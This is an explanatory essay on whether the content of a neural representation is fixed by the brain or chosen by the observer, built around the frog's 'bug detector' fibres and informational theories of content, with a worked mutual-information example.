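# Can an observer choose the concepts that describe what a brain state represents?

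## What does it mean to say that a brain state represents something?

A neural representation is a state of a nervous system that stands for something else, usually something outside the animal. Neuroscientists use such states to explain how an animal's behaviour comes to fit its surroundings. For example, they hold that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus represent where the rat is. In a simpler case, a frog's eye contains cells that fire when a small dark object moves past, and the frog snaps at such objects. Researchers have taken these cells to represent "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food", and the same recordings seem consistent with all three. On one view, at most one of these labels is correct, and something about the frog makes it correct. On another view, the scientist may choose among them, much as she may choose between inches and centimetres.

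### The frog recordings

The recordings come from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's optic nerve by switching small spots of light on and off. Lettvin's group suspected that spots were the wrong stimulus, so they showed the frog things it would eat, things it would flee and various geometrical figures. They placed the frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and moved objects across the inner surface with a magnet held on the outside. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve or from the tectum, the part of the brain where those fibres end.

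They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to moving edges only, and another to dimming. They named the fourth kind "net convexity detectors". A convexity fibre fires when a small dark object, about 3 degrees across or less (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2), enters the patch of the scene to which the fibre is sensitive. It keeps firing if the object stops there, and fires more if the object moves in jerks. Changes in the general lighting do not affect it, and it does not respond to long straight edges. When the experimenters pushed a large dark square through the patch, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first, but not at all if an edge did.

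The nicest demonstration used a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's-eye view. Waving the whole photograph in front of the eye produced no response in the fibre. Moving a fly-sized object over the photograph with a magnet produced a strong response, but the fibre stopped responding when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together.

The frog's feeding habits match what excites the convexity fibres. A frog will starve among edible things that do not move, and it will leap at a dangled piece of meat or any other small moving object. But this match is the study's only evidence that the fibres drive feeding. Lettvin and colleagues held each frog against a cork platform under a moist cloth, which makes a frog go still, so the animals were not catching anything during the recordings. It is reasonable to infer that the fibres drive feeding, but the study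 did not observe them doing so.

Each of the competing labels has some basis in the 1959 paper. Its term "convexity detector" is close to "small dark moving thing", but the researchers also said they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". They wrote that the purpose of a frog's vision is to get it food and keep it away from predators, which favours "food". Their official rule was that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most. This rule is mostly objective, but it can identify only qualities that the experimenter thought to vary and had a word for.

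### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers call the physical state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents, or represents something as being, its content. In the frog, the vehicle might be the firing of one convexity fibre and the content might be "fly". Vehicles can be hard to identify too. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, notes that researchers often define them loosely, as neurons or spikes or some other pattern of activity. The frog's vehicle could equally be the firing of a cell deeper in the tectum that combines signals from several kinds of fibre, and "food" may sound more natural as the content of that cell's firing than as the content of a fibre's firing in the eye.

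The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what content it has. The frog labels raise the question of content, because someone who says "fly" and someone who says "food" already agree that the fibre represents something.

The labels differ in what counts as a mistake by the frog. A vehicle misrepresents when it represents something as what it is not, as when a person at night mistakes a cow for a horse. If the frog snaps at a live fly, the fibre has represented the fly correctly under any of the labels. If the frog snaps at a dangled scrap of dark meat, the fibre has misrepresented the meat if it means "fly", but not if it means "food" or "small dark moving thing". If an inedible pellet is dangled instead, the fibre represents it correctly only if it means "small dark moving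 thing".

Most philosophers think that a state counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. A thought that there is a fire meets this condition, because it can be false. Smoke means fire in a weaker sense, which philosophers call natural meaning. This kind of meaning cannot be false, because smoke that did not come from a fire never meant fire.

If the correct label for a state is whatever causes it, the state can never be wrong. Horses and cows at night both cause the state that we wanted to mean "horse", so it would mean "horse or cow at night", and a person who took a cow for a horse would have made no mistake. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this disjunction problem to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The frog's fibre would likewise mean "fly or meat or pellet", and no snap would be an error. The proposal also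 doesn't settle whether the fibre represents the fly or the dark patch that the fly casts on the retina, since both are causes of its firing.

Causal theorists have tried several repairs. One is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. That may exclude the cow, but it helps much less with the frog. If most small dark moving things around an ordinary pond are edible insects, normal conditions don't determine which of the three labels is correct. The most popular family of repairs is teleosemantics, on which content depends on the biological function of the vehicle or of the systems that use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no repair is generally accepted.

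### The evidence neuroscientists use

Neuroscientists mostly argue from experiments that a brain state represents something, without first settling on a theory of content. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the experimental findings into four kinds: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Its opening example is the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces.

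A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature. Brain scans show more activity in the face area when people look at faces than when they look at houses, so the activity carries information about whether a face was present. A response is specific to a feature if changes in the feature account for most of the changes in the response. The face area's lack of response to houses and other objects is evidence of specificity. A response is invariant if other features make no further difference to it once the feature of interest is fixed. For example, the face area responds to a face from the side as well as from the front. Pohl and colleagues warn that inferences to specificity and invariance rest on failures to find an effect, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

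Functionality means that the brain goes on to use the information. Recordings alone cannot establish that it does, and the best evidence comes from intervening on brain activity. In a 1990 experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, researchers electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

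The frog's convexity fibres meet three of the four standards fairly well. They are sensitive to small dark moving objects, they stay quiet for straight edges and for changes in general lighting, and they respond in much the same way when the light is some 300 times dimmer. The evidence is missing for the fourth standard, functionality, because Lettvin's group did not stimulate a fibre to see whether the frog would snap.

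None of this yet says which feature to write on the label, and Pohl and colleagues give an example of how that can go wrong. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a brain response represents the ripeness of apples, and uses a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones do not. A response that tracks colour will appear to track ripeness. If the experimenter switches to a variety that can be green and ripe, and treats colour as a feature in its own right, the apparent sensitivity to ripeness vanishes. The verdict depends on which features the experimenter compares. (The choice also affects the numerical measures of information that Pohl and colleagues use to make their terms exact.)

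The same test seems to favour "small dark moving thing" over "fly". A fly-sized object on a magnet excited the fibre very well, so being a fly apparently adds nothing to being small, dark and in motion. But a defender of "fly" could reply that the frog may just be bad at telling flies from pellets. Pohl and colleagues allow that representations can be inaccurate, as when someone who is bad at telling trees apart represents a tree as a beech and is often wrong. The experiments show what excites the fibre, but we still have to decide which of those things to count as errors. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to organise how neuroscientists study representations, not to settle what a representation is.

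The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey argue that the evidence doesn't show that neurons represent anything. Their paper, which Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*, criticises a 2024 version of the framework. They argue that treating the neural state as a "causal mediator", with no representation involved, explains and predicts just as much. They would want further evidence, such as how higher-level operations use the state. If they are right, the frog recordings leave open whether the fibre has any content, let alone what that content is.

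### What researchers mean by the word

The question is difficult partly because "represents" can mean several things. Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording reviewed how neuroscientists use the word and found three aspects, which Penn Today illustrates with a mouse that sees a predator. The neural activity correlates with the predator, it causes the mouse to hide or run, and it exists to help the mouse survive. A neuroscientist who says that the activity "represents the predator" may mean only the first of these, the first two, or all three.

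In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tried to measure how unclear the word "represent" is. The 736 people who completed their survey read about experiments in which a neuron or brain area responds to pictures of things such as faces. They rated on a seven-point scale whether they would say that the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, carries information about it, responds to it or processes it.

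The overwhelming majority of participants agreed that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether "represents" applied to a concrete case, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposed camps. The same people were comfortable with "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". Whether the case involved a single neuron or a whole brain area made very little difference. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces, but among neuroscientists this effect was too small to be significant. Evidence that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on "represents", which is odd if functionality is one of the field's four standard kinds of evidence.

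In the last scenario, an area that responds to faces responds once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house. Favela and Machery infer that these researchers may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. Some of the reluctance could also come from the labelling problem, because a participant who had not settled on "face" as the area's content would have had no grounds for calling the response an error.

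Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, calls the survey's conclusion premature. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a podcast, Favela and Machery discussed the term with Krakauer and the philosophers Frances Egan and Rosa Cao. Machery explained that he and Favela use "unclear" to mean that neuroscientists commit themselves to very little when they call something a representation, and "confused" to mean that they use one word for two things, signs and representations. Favela would like to drop the word. Machery has come to suspect that its looseness is useful, and Favela compared it to "gene", which biologists in different specialties understand differently but still use to talk to each other. Cao would let neuroscientists keep the word, provided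 that nobody switches from its neural sense to its mental one and thinks they have explained the mind.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, also defend the looseness, as unavoidable while nobody knows what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like. One of their examples bears directly on the frog. If you press on your eyes, you see flashes, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these neurons represent light, because they want to explain vision, and only the response to light is conventionally connected with it.

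### Three claims of content realism

Whether such interests merely help scientists to find the content, or help to make it what it is, divides realists about content from their opponents. Content realism combines three claims:

- Contents exist: some vehicles really do represent something.
- Contents do not derive from our interpretation of the vehicles.
- Contents help to explain behaviour.

One can accept some of these and reject others. The sign "%" has a meaning, but only because people agree to use it that way. A neuron's content might likewise exist only because neuroscientists interpret the neuron as having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises this worry about V4, a visual area whose activity many neuroscientists take to represent colour: if cognitive scientists decide what counts as accurate for V4, their theory describes what its activity represents for them, when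 they wanted to know what it represents for the system it belongs to. Alternatively, content might be independent of us but play no part in how the brain works, just as the thumping of a heart is real but does not help pump blood.

The choice among "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" does little damage to the claim that contents exist, since people can disagree about a content without doubting that there is one. The choice also does not directly threaten the claim that contents explain behaviour. The same fibre fires and the same snap follows whichever label one prefers, and whether content adds anything to that causal story needs a separate argument. Egan, in her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, treats talk of content as a gloss on the causal account, and her argument does involve the choice of label. According to Heemskerk's (2025) reconstruction in *Decoding Cognitive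 Neuroscience*, a scientist could describe the face area's content as "face", "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line", and picks "face" because it communicates best. But to conclude that content explains nothing, the argument also relies on the claim that content derives from the scientist's purposes.

The frog example therefore challenges the idea that content is independent of interpretation. Ramsey (2020), in *Defending Representation Realism*, describes the deflationist as someone who denies that any content is objectively real and independent of our explanatory goals, and the example seems to support that view. If the fibre means "fly" when a zoologist describes it and "small dark moving thing" when a physiologist does, then its content changes with the describer while nothing changes in the frog. A realist can reply that scientists choose their words without changing the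 facts, just as a length is the same in inches and centimetres. But inches and centimetres never give conflicting answers about whether a plank fits a gap, whereas "fly" makes the snap at the pellet an error and "small dark moving thing" does not. The realist needs either something in the frog or its history that favours one label, or an account of how the same snap can be an error under one correct description and not under another.

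## Why might an observer be free to choose the concepts that describe neural content?

A scientist needs some label for the frog's fibre. If "fly" and "small dark moving thing" let her predict the frog's behaviour equally well, she may see no need to ask which is right and could reasonably choose whichever she prefers.

Stating the argument behind this attitude takes two technical terms. A description domain is the set of concepts from which an observer picks when stating a content, for example {fly, pellet, other}. A bridging law is a lawlike statement that links the terms of one vocabulary to those of another, here terms for contents to neural states and behaviour. The argument then goes:

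1. The activity of a vehicle covaries with many properties of the animal's surroundings.
2. For each of these properties, some description domain contains a name for it.
3. Scientists judge a theory by what it predicts and explains.
4. Bridging laws carry the predictions made in one description domain over to another.
5. Therefore, an observer's choice of description domain does not affect whether the theory is correct.

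This is a reconstruction. Its premises come from several authors, some of whom reject the conclusion.

To see how this is meant to work, suppose that the convexity fibres drive the frog's snap. A zoologist holds that a fibre represents a fly whenever it fires above a certain rate, and that a frog snaps when its fibre represents a fly. A physicist holds the same two laws with "small dark moving thing" in place of "fly". Both know from Lettvin's recordings that a dangled pellet will make the fibre fire. Both therefore predict that the frog will snap, though the zoologist says the fibre represents a fly and the physicist says it represents a small dark moving thing. No experiment on the frog could distinguish the two theories, because combining the two laws in either one removes the content term and leaves the same prediction, that the frog snaps whenever the fibre fires above that rate.

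### Where the premises come from

Few would dispute that a vehicle covaries with many properties. Chris Eliasmith pointed out in *How Neurons Mean* (2000) that a dog causes the state that represents it, but so do the photons that hit the retina and, further back, the dog's ancestors. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) considers "fly", "dark moving dot" and "nutrient" in the case of the frog. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across four disciplines, describes a permissive concept on which a state plausibly represents many such things at once. However, this concept does not clearly determine the content of a particular state, and it provides no principle for identifying errors.

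The second premise, that we can name each of these properties in some vocabulary, has parallels in other sciences. Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, notes that we can describe a gas with statistical or Newtonian mechanics, and a computer chip in voltages and currents or in 1s and 0s. In neuroscience, some researchers call certain neurons in the visual area V1 "edge detectors", and others call the same neurons "orientation filters". But these names come with different claims about whether the rest of the brain uses the firing to detect edges or to analyse how orientation changes across an image. If those claims lead to different predictions, the choice between the names is not free even by the argument's own standard.

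The third premise, about how scientists judge theories, is close to Eliasmith's view of descriptions of the brain. He thinks that a good description must explain and predict behaviour. However, he also wants a simple mapping from the data to the description, a helpful way of dividing the system into parts, an account of why neural responses vary, and mechanisms specific enough for scientists to intervene on. (He grants that people could mean other things by "good".)

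He also comes close to the fourth premise. He argues that a mathematical description describes something because a defined mapping links it to physical states. Scientists are justified in using Newton's mechanics, although it is less accurate than Einstein's, only because they know how the two relate. But his examples are voltages and switches, not contents such as "fly". Anyone who wants the premise to hold for contents still has to find the laws, and these should not be mere definitions.

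Eliasmith rejects the conclusion, at least for the four kinds of mathematical description he compares: computational, dynamical, statistical and control theoretic. (Control theory is the engineering theory of how one part of a system steers another.) All four are powerful enough to describe what the brain does, so if that were the only standard, a scientist could choose any of them. But he concludes that control theory does best on his longer list of standards, and that scientists should eventually translate the other descriptions into it. As long as the standard stays the same, he writes, one description will be best for a given class of phenomena, so the result is not "unbridled relativism". He allows, however, that the standard may be partly psychological, since it may include simplicity. A description could then be judged best because it is simpler, which would not make the others false.

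### Decoding position, and position squared

Eliasmith's own theory of neural representation faces the same problem about contents, and here he comes closest to letting the observer choose. In *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, Eliasmith (2003) starts from the engineer's notion of a code, which consists of an encoding and a decoding. In Morse code, the encoding turns letters into dots and dashes, and the decoding turns them back into letters. In the brain, the encoding is the process by which a stimulus makes neurons fire. Neuroscientists often consider only the encoding. They show an animal a dog, see which neurons fire and conclude that those neurons represent a dog. Eliasmith thinks this is not enough, because a representation has to be able to stand in for what it represents, and the firing couldn't stand in for the dog if nobody could recover anything about the dog from it. So a representation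 also needs a decoding, which recovers some property of the stimulus from the firing.

A good decoding can be simple even though neurons respond to stimuli in complicated, nonlinear ways. One can often recover the stimulus well by multiplying each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adding up the results. One chooses the weights that minimize the difference between the decoded value and the true value across all the stimuli.

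*Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) uses the example of the lateral intraparietal cortex, a brain region that represents an object's horizontal position in degrees from the midline. Two invented neurons show how decoding works. Let *x* be the position, from −20 degrees on the far left to 20 on the far right. One neuron prefers the right and fires at (20 + *x*)²/40 spikes per second. The other prefers the left and fires at (20 − *x*)²/40. An object at 10 degrees makes them fire at 22.5 and 2.5 spikes per second. Half the difference between these rates is 10, and the same calculation recovers *x* exactly at every other position in the range.

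Adding the two rates instead of subtracting them, then multiplying the sum by 20 and taking away 400, gives 100, the square of the position. This recipe also works at every position. The same spikes therefore yield both position and position squared, and a larger population of neurons could yield many more variables. If decoding is part of what makes the firing a representation, the theory needs a way to determine which decoding matters.

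Eliasmith's rule is to pick the decoded variable whose value determines the values of all the others. Between position and position squared, this means picking position. An object at 10 degrees must have a squared position of 100, but a squared position of 100 could mean 10 degrees to the right or 10 degrees to the left.

As Eliasmith acknowledges, the rule can end in a tie. If objects only ever appeared on the right, one could get from position squared back to position by taking the square root, and each variable would be a function of the other. Position cubed ties with position even if objects appear on both sides. He breaks such ties by choosing the variable whose units belong to a "coherent and useful theory". "Position" is a standard category in the sciences and "position squared" is not, so he says that the neurons represent position. (For an object that can be on either side, the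 rule had already settled that case without the tie-break.)

His reason is that theories in neuroscience ought to fit with our other physical theories. Animals represent the world, so we should begin by supposing that they represent the properties we use to describe it. He asks for our descriptions of cognitive systems to be consistent with our descriptions of the world, not for realism about every property we currently use.

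Under the tie-break, what the neurons represent depends partly on scientists' interests, because "useful" presumably means useful to scientists. But this leaves scientists little to decide. Two variables tie only when each is a function of the other, so both distinguish exactly the same stimuli, and choosing between them is like choosing between inches and centimetres. For example, anyone who knows an object's position also knows the cube of that position, and a decoded estimate that is wrong about one is wrong about the other.

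The frog's labels, by contrast, would tie only in a very unusual pond, where flies were the frog's only food, were the only small dark things that moved, and never sat still. In that pond, if a fly, food or a small dark moving thing were present, the other two would be too. Even then the tie-break would not help much, because zoology uses "fly", ecology uses "food" and the study of vision uses "small dark moving thing".

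The tie between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" disappears once someone dangles a pellet over the pond. The fibre fires for the pellet much as it does for a fly, so an observer can no longer reliably decode from the firing whether a fly is there, though they can still decode whether something small, dark and moving is there. Eliasmith's rule therefore favours "small dark moving thing" and leaves the observer no choice. A defender of "fly" could again call the response to the pellet a mistake, but would then have to reject the rule.

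### The observer's place in the theory

Eliasmith's general account of representation does not include an observer. He proposes that a vehicle represents a content regarding a referent with respect to a system. The system is the animal's whole nervous system, and the vehicle is a neuron or a set of neurons in it. The referent is the external thing the representation is about. By "content" Eliasmith means only the properties that the vehicle ascribes to the referent. If someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night, the referent is the cow and the content is the property of being a horse.

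Eliasmith's schema has four places, instead of the usual three, to make room for error. In information theory, a channel carries information with respect to a receiver, and this information is never wrong about anything. Theories of representation with the same three-part structure tend to conflate the thing represented with the properties ascribed to it. Separating them lets us say that a vehicle ascribes to a referent a property that the referent lacks. To find the referent, Eliasmith looks for the external causes on which the vehicle's activity has the strongest statistical dependence. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, has a similar rule based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Artiga and Sebastián (2020), in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, compare the two proposals.

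If the observer's choice helped determine content, the schema would need a fifth place for the description domain. The frog's fibre would then have one content relative to {fly, pellet, other} and another relative to {food, not food}. Eliasmith offers no such place, and elsewhere he treats the observer's concepts as a problem. In *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (2005), he complains that neuroscientists usually choose a set of stimuli in advance, such as crosses, bars, spirals and gratings, record how a neuron responds to them, and then use their own knowledge of the stimuli to say what the neuron represents. In the frog recordings, one of his examples, the experimenter knows independently what is moving in front of the frog, whereas the frog has only what its receptors provide.

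Eliasmith thinks it is dangerous to let the experimenter's prior commitments determine the result. He wants scientists to also take what he calls the animal's perspective, and ask what is likely to be in the environment given how the neurons are firing. Fitzhugh did something like this in 1958. He tried to infer the stimulus from a nerve fibre's response, and used what he knew about the stimulus only to check his answers.

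This reduces the observer's influence but doesn't remove it. The observer still has to list the candidate stimuli before asking which of them the spikes make likely, and a list with "fly" and "pellet" will give a different answer from a list with only "food". Eliasmith hopes that by testing many features of the environment we can "discover, not stipulate" what a vehicle refers to, and he expects some surprises.

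Usher limits the list differently, holding that a cell's firing indicates which of the kinds "known by the network" is most likely to be present. Presumably a frog that cannot tell pellets from flies does not know them as separate kinds, even if a zoologist does. Usher also describes an experiment in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some cells in the prefrontal cortex came to respond to cats. When the task changed so that another feature mattered, such as having long legs, some of those cells began responding to that feature. On his theory, those cells now represent animals with long legs because the monkeys changed, and nothing in the theory lets a scientist change what the cells represent by switching vocabulary.

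### A choice of words or a choice of facts

The claim that an observer may choose the concepts has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, she chooses the words for a fact that does not depend on her choice. On the strong reading, there is no fact about what the brain state represents until she has chosen a domain of concepts for describing it. A content realist can accept the weak reading but not the strong one, because realists claim that a brain state's content does not derive from our interpretation of it.

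The numbered premises mostly support the weak reading. A vehicle would covary with many properties of its surroundings even if nobody had ever studied it. We choose which of those properties to name, but naming a property does not create it. Bridging laws, if anything, count against the strong reading. A law linking "represents a fly" to a rate of firing can be true or false only if "represents a fly" already applies to some things and not to others. A defender of the strong reading could reply that the observer's choice determines what the phrase applies to. But then the choice alone would settle which states represent a fly, and the law would only describe the result.

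Still, the weak reading fits the frog example poorly, because the labels have conflicting implications about whether the snap at the pellet was a mistake. One could say that the labels summarise a single fact in different ways, namely the fibre's whole pattern of response, and the zoologist and the physicist do agree about that pattern. But the claim that the observer is also free to decide what counts as a mistake requires the strong reading, which the premises are not enough to support.

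The argument concludes that the choice of domain doesn't affect whether a theory is correct, but the choice could still affect whether a content attribution (the statement that a given vehicle has a given content) is correct. Suppose a third scientist joins the zoologist and the physicist. She holds that the fibre represents Tuesday whenever it fires above a certain rate, and that a frog snaps when its fibre represents Tuesday. Her theory predicts the same snaps as theirs. If predicting the snaps were enough to make an attribution correct, the fibre would represent Tuesday.

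The fibre's firing does not covary with Tuesdays, but anyone who rejects the Tuesday attribution for that reason concedes that a content attribution must be judged by something besides the predictions of the theory that contains it. If covariation is a further test, "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all pass it to some degree, so passing it does not show that all three attributions are correct, or that any of them is.

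*How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk 2024) describes a leading theory of face recognition, in which the brain maps its perceptual representation of a face onto a standard template called a face-space, where it can compare the face with stored ones. The theory is meant to explain how we recognise people from the side or in poor light, and it refers throughout to what brain states represent. Cognitive scientists apparently manage to assess this explanation even though they have no general theory of what gives a state its content and no shared procedure for determining that content.

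Egan would say that an observer is free to choose the concepts because content plays no role in the theory proper. If Egan is right, the theory's success doesn't support the attributions of content. Heemskerk disagrees, and argues that researchers in some areas of cognitive neuroscience follow an unstated rule that a state's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. If so, an attribution could break the rule, and therefore be wrong, even in a theory that predicts very well.

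A defender of the strong reading could try to complete the argument by adding the premise that for a content attribution to be correct is just for it to belong to a successful theory. That is a possible view of content, but none of the numbered premises implies it, and it would need some restriction to exclude the Tuesday example.

Alternatively, the defender could argue that nothing about the frog favours one label over another, so only the observer can decide. Usher's criticisms of teleosemantics provide part of this argument. If most of the dark moving dots in a frog's environment are flies, the history of what its ancestors ate may not distinguish flies from dots. Usher reports Fodor's remark that Darwin cares how many flies the frog eats, not how anyone describes them. A teleosemanticist can answer that selection favours whichever property helped the frog's ancestors to survive. Usher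 replies that, in that case, the property is being a nutrient, and the frog does not represent flies.

Usher thinks that an animal's present ability to sort things into categories can settle what its history leaves open, so he does not conclude that the observer decides. To support the strong reading, one would have to show that neither these abilities nor anything else about the frog settles the content. Even then, the content might be indeterminate, and one would need another argument to show that an observer can make it determinate by choosing a word.

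## How does the choice of concepts change what a neuron is measured to represent?

Usher, Eliasmith and Heemskerk all hold, roughly, that a neuron represents whatever its firing has the strongest statistical relationship with. If they are right, facts about the frog might determine the label after all, because a scientist can count how often the fibre fires for flies and how often for pellets. But she has to supply the categories she counts in, and simple arithmetic shows how much her choice can change the result.

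### An invented pond

Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty on which Usher's rule relies, is measured in bits. Let S be what is in front of the frog at a given moment and R be what the fibre does. The formula compares how often each stimulus s and each response r occur together with how often they would coincide by chance, and averages over all the pairs:

I(S; R) = Σ P(s, r) × log₂( P(s, r) / (P(s) × P(r)) )

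If the stimulus made no difference to the fibre, every ratio would be 1, so every logarithm and the total would be 0. The total is easier to calculate in the equivalent form I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S), where H(R), the entropy of R, is the uncertainty about the fibre before looking at the pond, and H(R | S) is the average uncertainty left after looking. A fibre that fires with probability *p* has an entropy of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 bit if firing is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and 0 if it is certain.

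In an invented pond, there is at any moment a 0.20 chance that a fly is in the patch of the scene that the fibre covers, and a 0.05 chance that an inedible pellet is moving there on a thread. The remaining 0.75 covers everything else, including an empty patch. The fibre fires with probability 0.9 for a fly, 0.9 for a pellet and 0.04 for everything else. Its overall probability of firing is therefore 0.255 (0.18 + 0.045 + 0.03), so the entropy of whether it fires is about 0.82 bits.

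Suppose an observer describes the pond with the domain {fly, other}. "Other" now lumps the pellets together with empty water, and the fibre fires for it with probability 0.094. Knowing whether a fly is present leaves an average uncertainty of 0.45 bits about the firing, so it carries about 0.37 bits of information. An observer who uses {small dark moving thing, other} does better. Her uncertainty drops to 0.30 bits, so her description carries about 0.52. ("Food or not" carries the same 0.37 bits as "fly or not", since flies are the only food in this pond.)

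Splitting "small dark moving thing" into "fly" and "pellet" adds no information about whether the neuron fires, because the chance of firing is 0.9 for both. If someone removes the pellets, so that the probability of "everything else" rises to 0.80, every small dark moving thing is a fly, and both labels carry about 0.46 bits of information about firing.

| Description domain | Bits, with pellets | Bits, without pellets |
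|---|---|---|
| {fly, other} | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| {small dark moving thing, other} | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| {fly, pellet, other} | 0.52 | 0.46 |

An observer who reports 0.37 bits and one who reports 0.52 can both be right, because they have measured different variables. They disagree only if they use the numbers to say what the fibre represents.

### Theories that pick a winner

On Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis, the causes that matter for a neuron's content are those with "the highest statistical dependence with the neural responses under all stimulus conditions". These responses are the neuron's whole profile, not a single burst of spikes, and he uses mutual information as a measure of the dependence. His main example is H1, a cell in the blowfly's visual system about four synapses behind the light receptors. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tethered a fly, recorded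 from H1 for a long time and estimated how often each velocity occurred together with each number of spikes. H1's responses depend most on horizontal velocity, so Eliasmith concludes that they mean something is moving at a particular velocity.

Usher states a similar idea as two inequalities. In the version given by Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if, for every other candidate j:

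- P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ)
- P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

The first inequality requires the state Rᵢ to be more likely given Sᵢ than given any other stimulus. The second requires Sᵢ to be more likely given Rᵢ than given any other state. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a group of neurons that responds to all kinds of mammals but happens to respond best to dogs. This group meets the first requirement for dogs, but it fails the second if the brain also has a group that responds specifically to dogs, because activity in that group makes a dog more likely than activity in the mammal group does.

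Both inequalities come from the mutual information of two single events, log( P(R | S) / P(R) ). For a given state, P(R) is the same for every stimulus, so it drops out when one compares stimuli.

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, also compares candidates, though his theory concerns terms in a "language of thought", the supposed inner code in which we think. In his theory, a term refers to the natural kind with the highest success rate for it. If horses have caused terms in a person's mind 100 times, and the term was *t* on 45 of those occasions, then horses have a success rate of 0.45 for *t*. Cows on dark nights sometimes cause "horse" thoughts, but cows mostly cause other thoughts, so their success rate for "horse" is low.

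Each of these theories identifies the content with whichever candidate scores highest, and the highest scorer on one list of candidates may not be the highest on another. Under Usher's first inequality, "fly" scores highest in {fly, other}, with 0.9 against 0.094. In {fly, pellet, other} it ties with "pellet" at 0.9, and since the inequality is strict, the fibre represents neither.

The second inequality doesn't break the tie, because both objects satisfy it. The probability of a fly is 0.71 when the fibre fires and 0.03 when it is silent, and the probability of a pellet is 0.18 when it fires and 0.007 when it is silent. A fly is about four times as likely as a pellet when the fibre fires, but Usher warns against comparing objects by their probability given the neural state, because an object could then be selected just for being common.

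Adding "small dark moving thing" to the list produces another tie, since it too makes the fibre fire with probability 0.9. Measured as single events, a fly, a pellet and a small dark moving thing each share 1.82 bits with the firing. The averages in the table differ for "fly" and "small dark moving thing" because they also include what the fibre does when the thing is absent. Both quantities are called mutual information, but they can lead to different conclusions about what the firing represents. If pellets made the fibre fire with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, "fly" would rank first without a tie under Usher's first inequality in {fly, pellet, other}. The average measure would still be higher for "small dark moving thing or not" (0.50 bits) than for "fly or not" (0.38 bits).

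Comparing single events also favours narrow kinds. A neuron's chance of firing for a broad kind is an average of its chances for the narrower kinds within it, so at least one narrower kind always has a chance at least as high. The frog's fibre fires more for things that move in jerks, so "fly moving in jerks" would beat "fly" if the list included it. Artiga and Sebastián make a related complaint using metamers, which are colours with different mixtures of wavelengths that affect the eye's cone cells in the same way. If one metamer made a cell in the visual cortex fire very slightly more reliably than its twin, the cell would represent only that one. They think its content is intuitively "either of the two".

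Rupert handles cases like this by saying that the term refers to both kinds if their success rates are equal or roughly equal, and well above the rest. That might cover a fly at 0.9 and a pellet at 0.8, but someone has to decide how close two rates must be to count as roughly equal.

### Relabelling and merging

The averaged measure obeys two general rules, which show how much freedom the observer has.

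First, relabelling stimuli one-to-one does not change the mutual information. The formula contains only probabilities, so every term in the sum stays the same if each stimulus gets a new, distinct name. An observer can therefore measure an angle in degrees or radians without changing the result, but cannot use mutual information to decide whether a neuron represents an object's position or the cube of its position.

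The second rule is that merging categories can preserve the information or lower it, but never raise it. Call the detailed description S and the description after merging T. Anyone who knows S also knows T, so we can think of learning S as learning T first and the remaining detail afterwards:

I(S; R) = I(T; R) + I(S; R | T)

The last term is the information the exact stimulus adds about the firing once we know its merged category. Mutual information is never negative, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(S; R). The two are equal only if each response has the same probability under all the stimuli we merged. Merging flies with pellets meets this condition, since both make the fibre fire with probability 0.9. The categories {fly, other} merge pellets with everything else, which combines firing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.04 and loses 0.15 bits.

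So an observer can choose freely among descriptions that are relabellings of each other, but she can't swap one for a coarser description, because that may leave out differences the neuron responds to. "Fly" and "small dark moving thing" are relabellings for everything that happens in the pond without pellets, but not in the pond with pellets.

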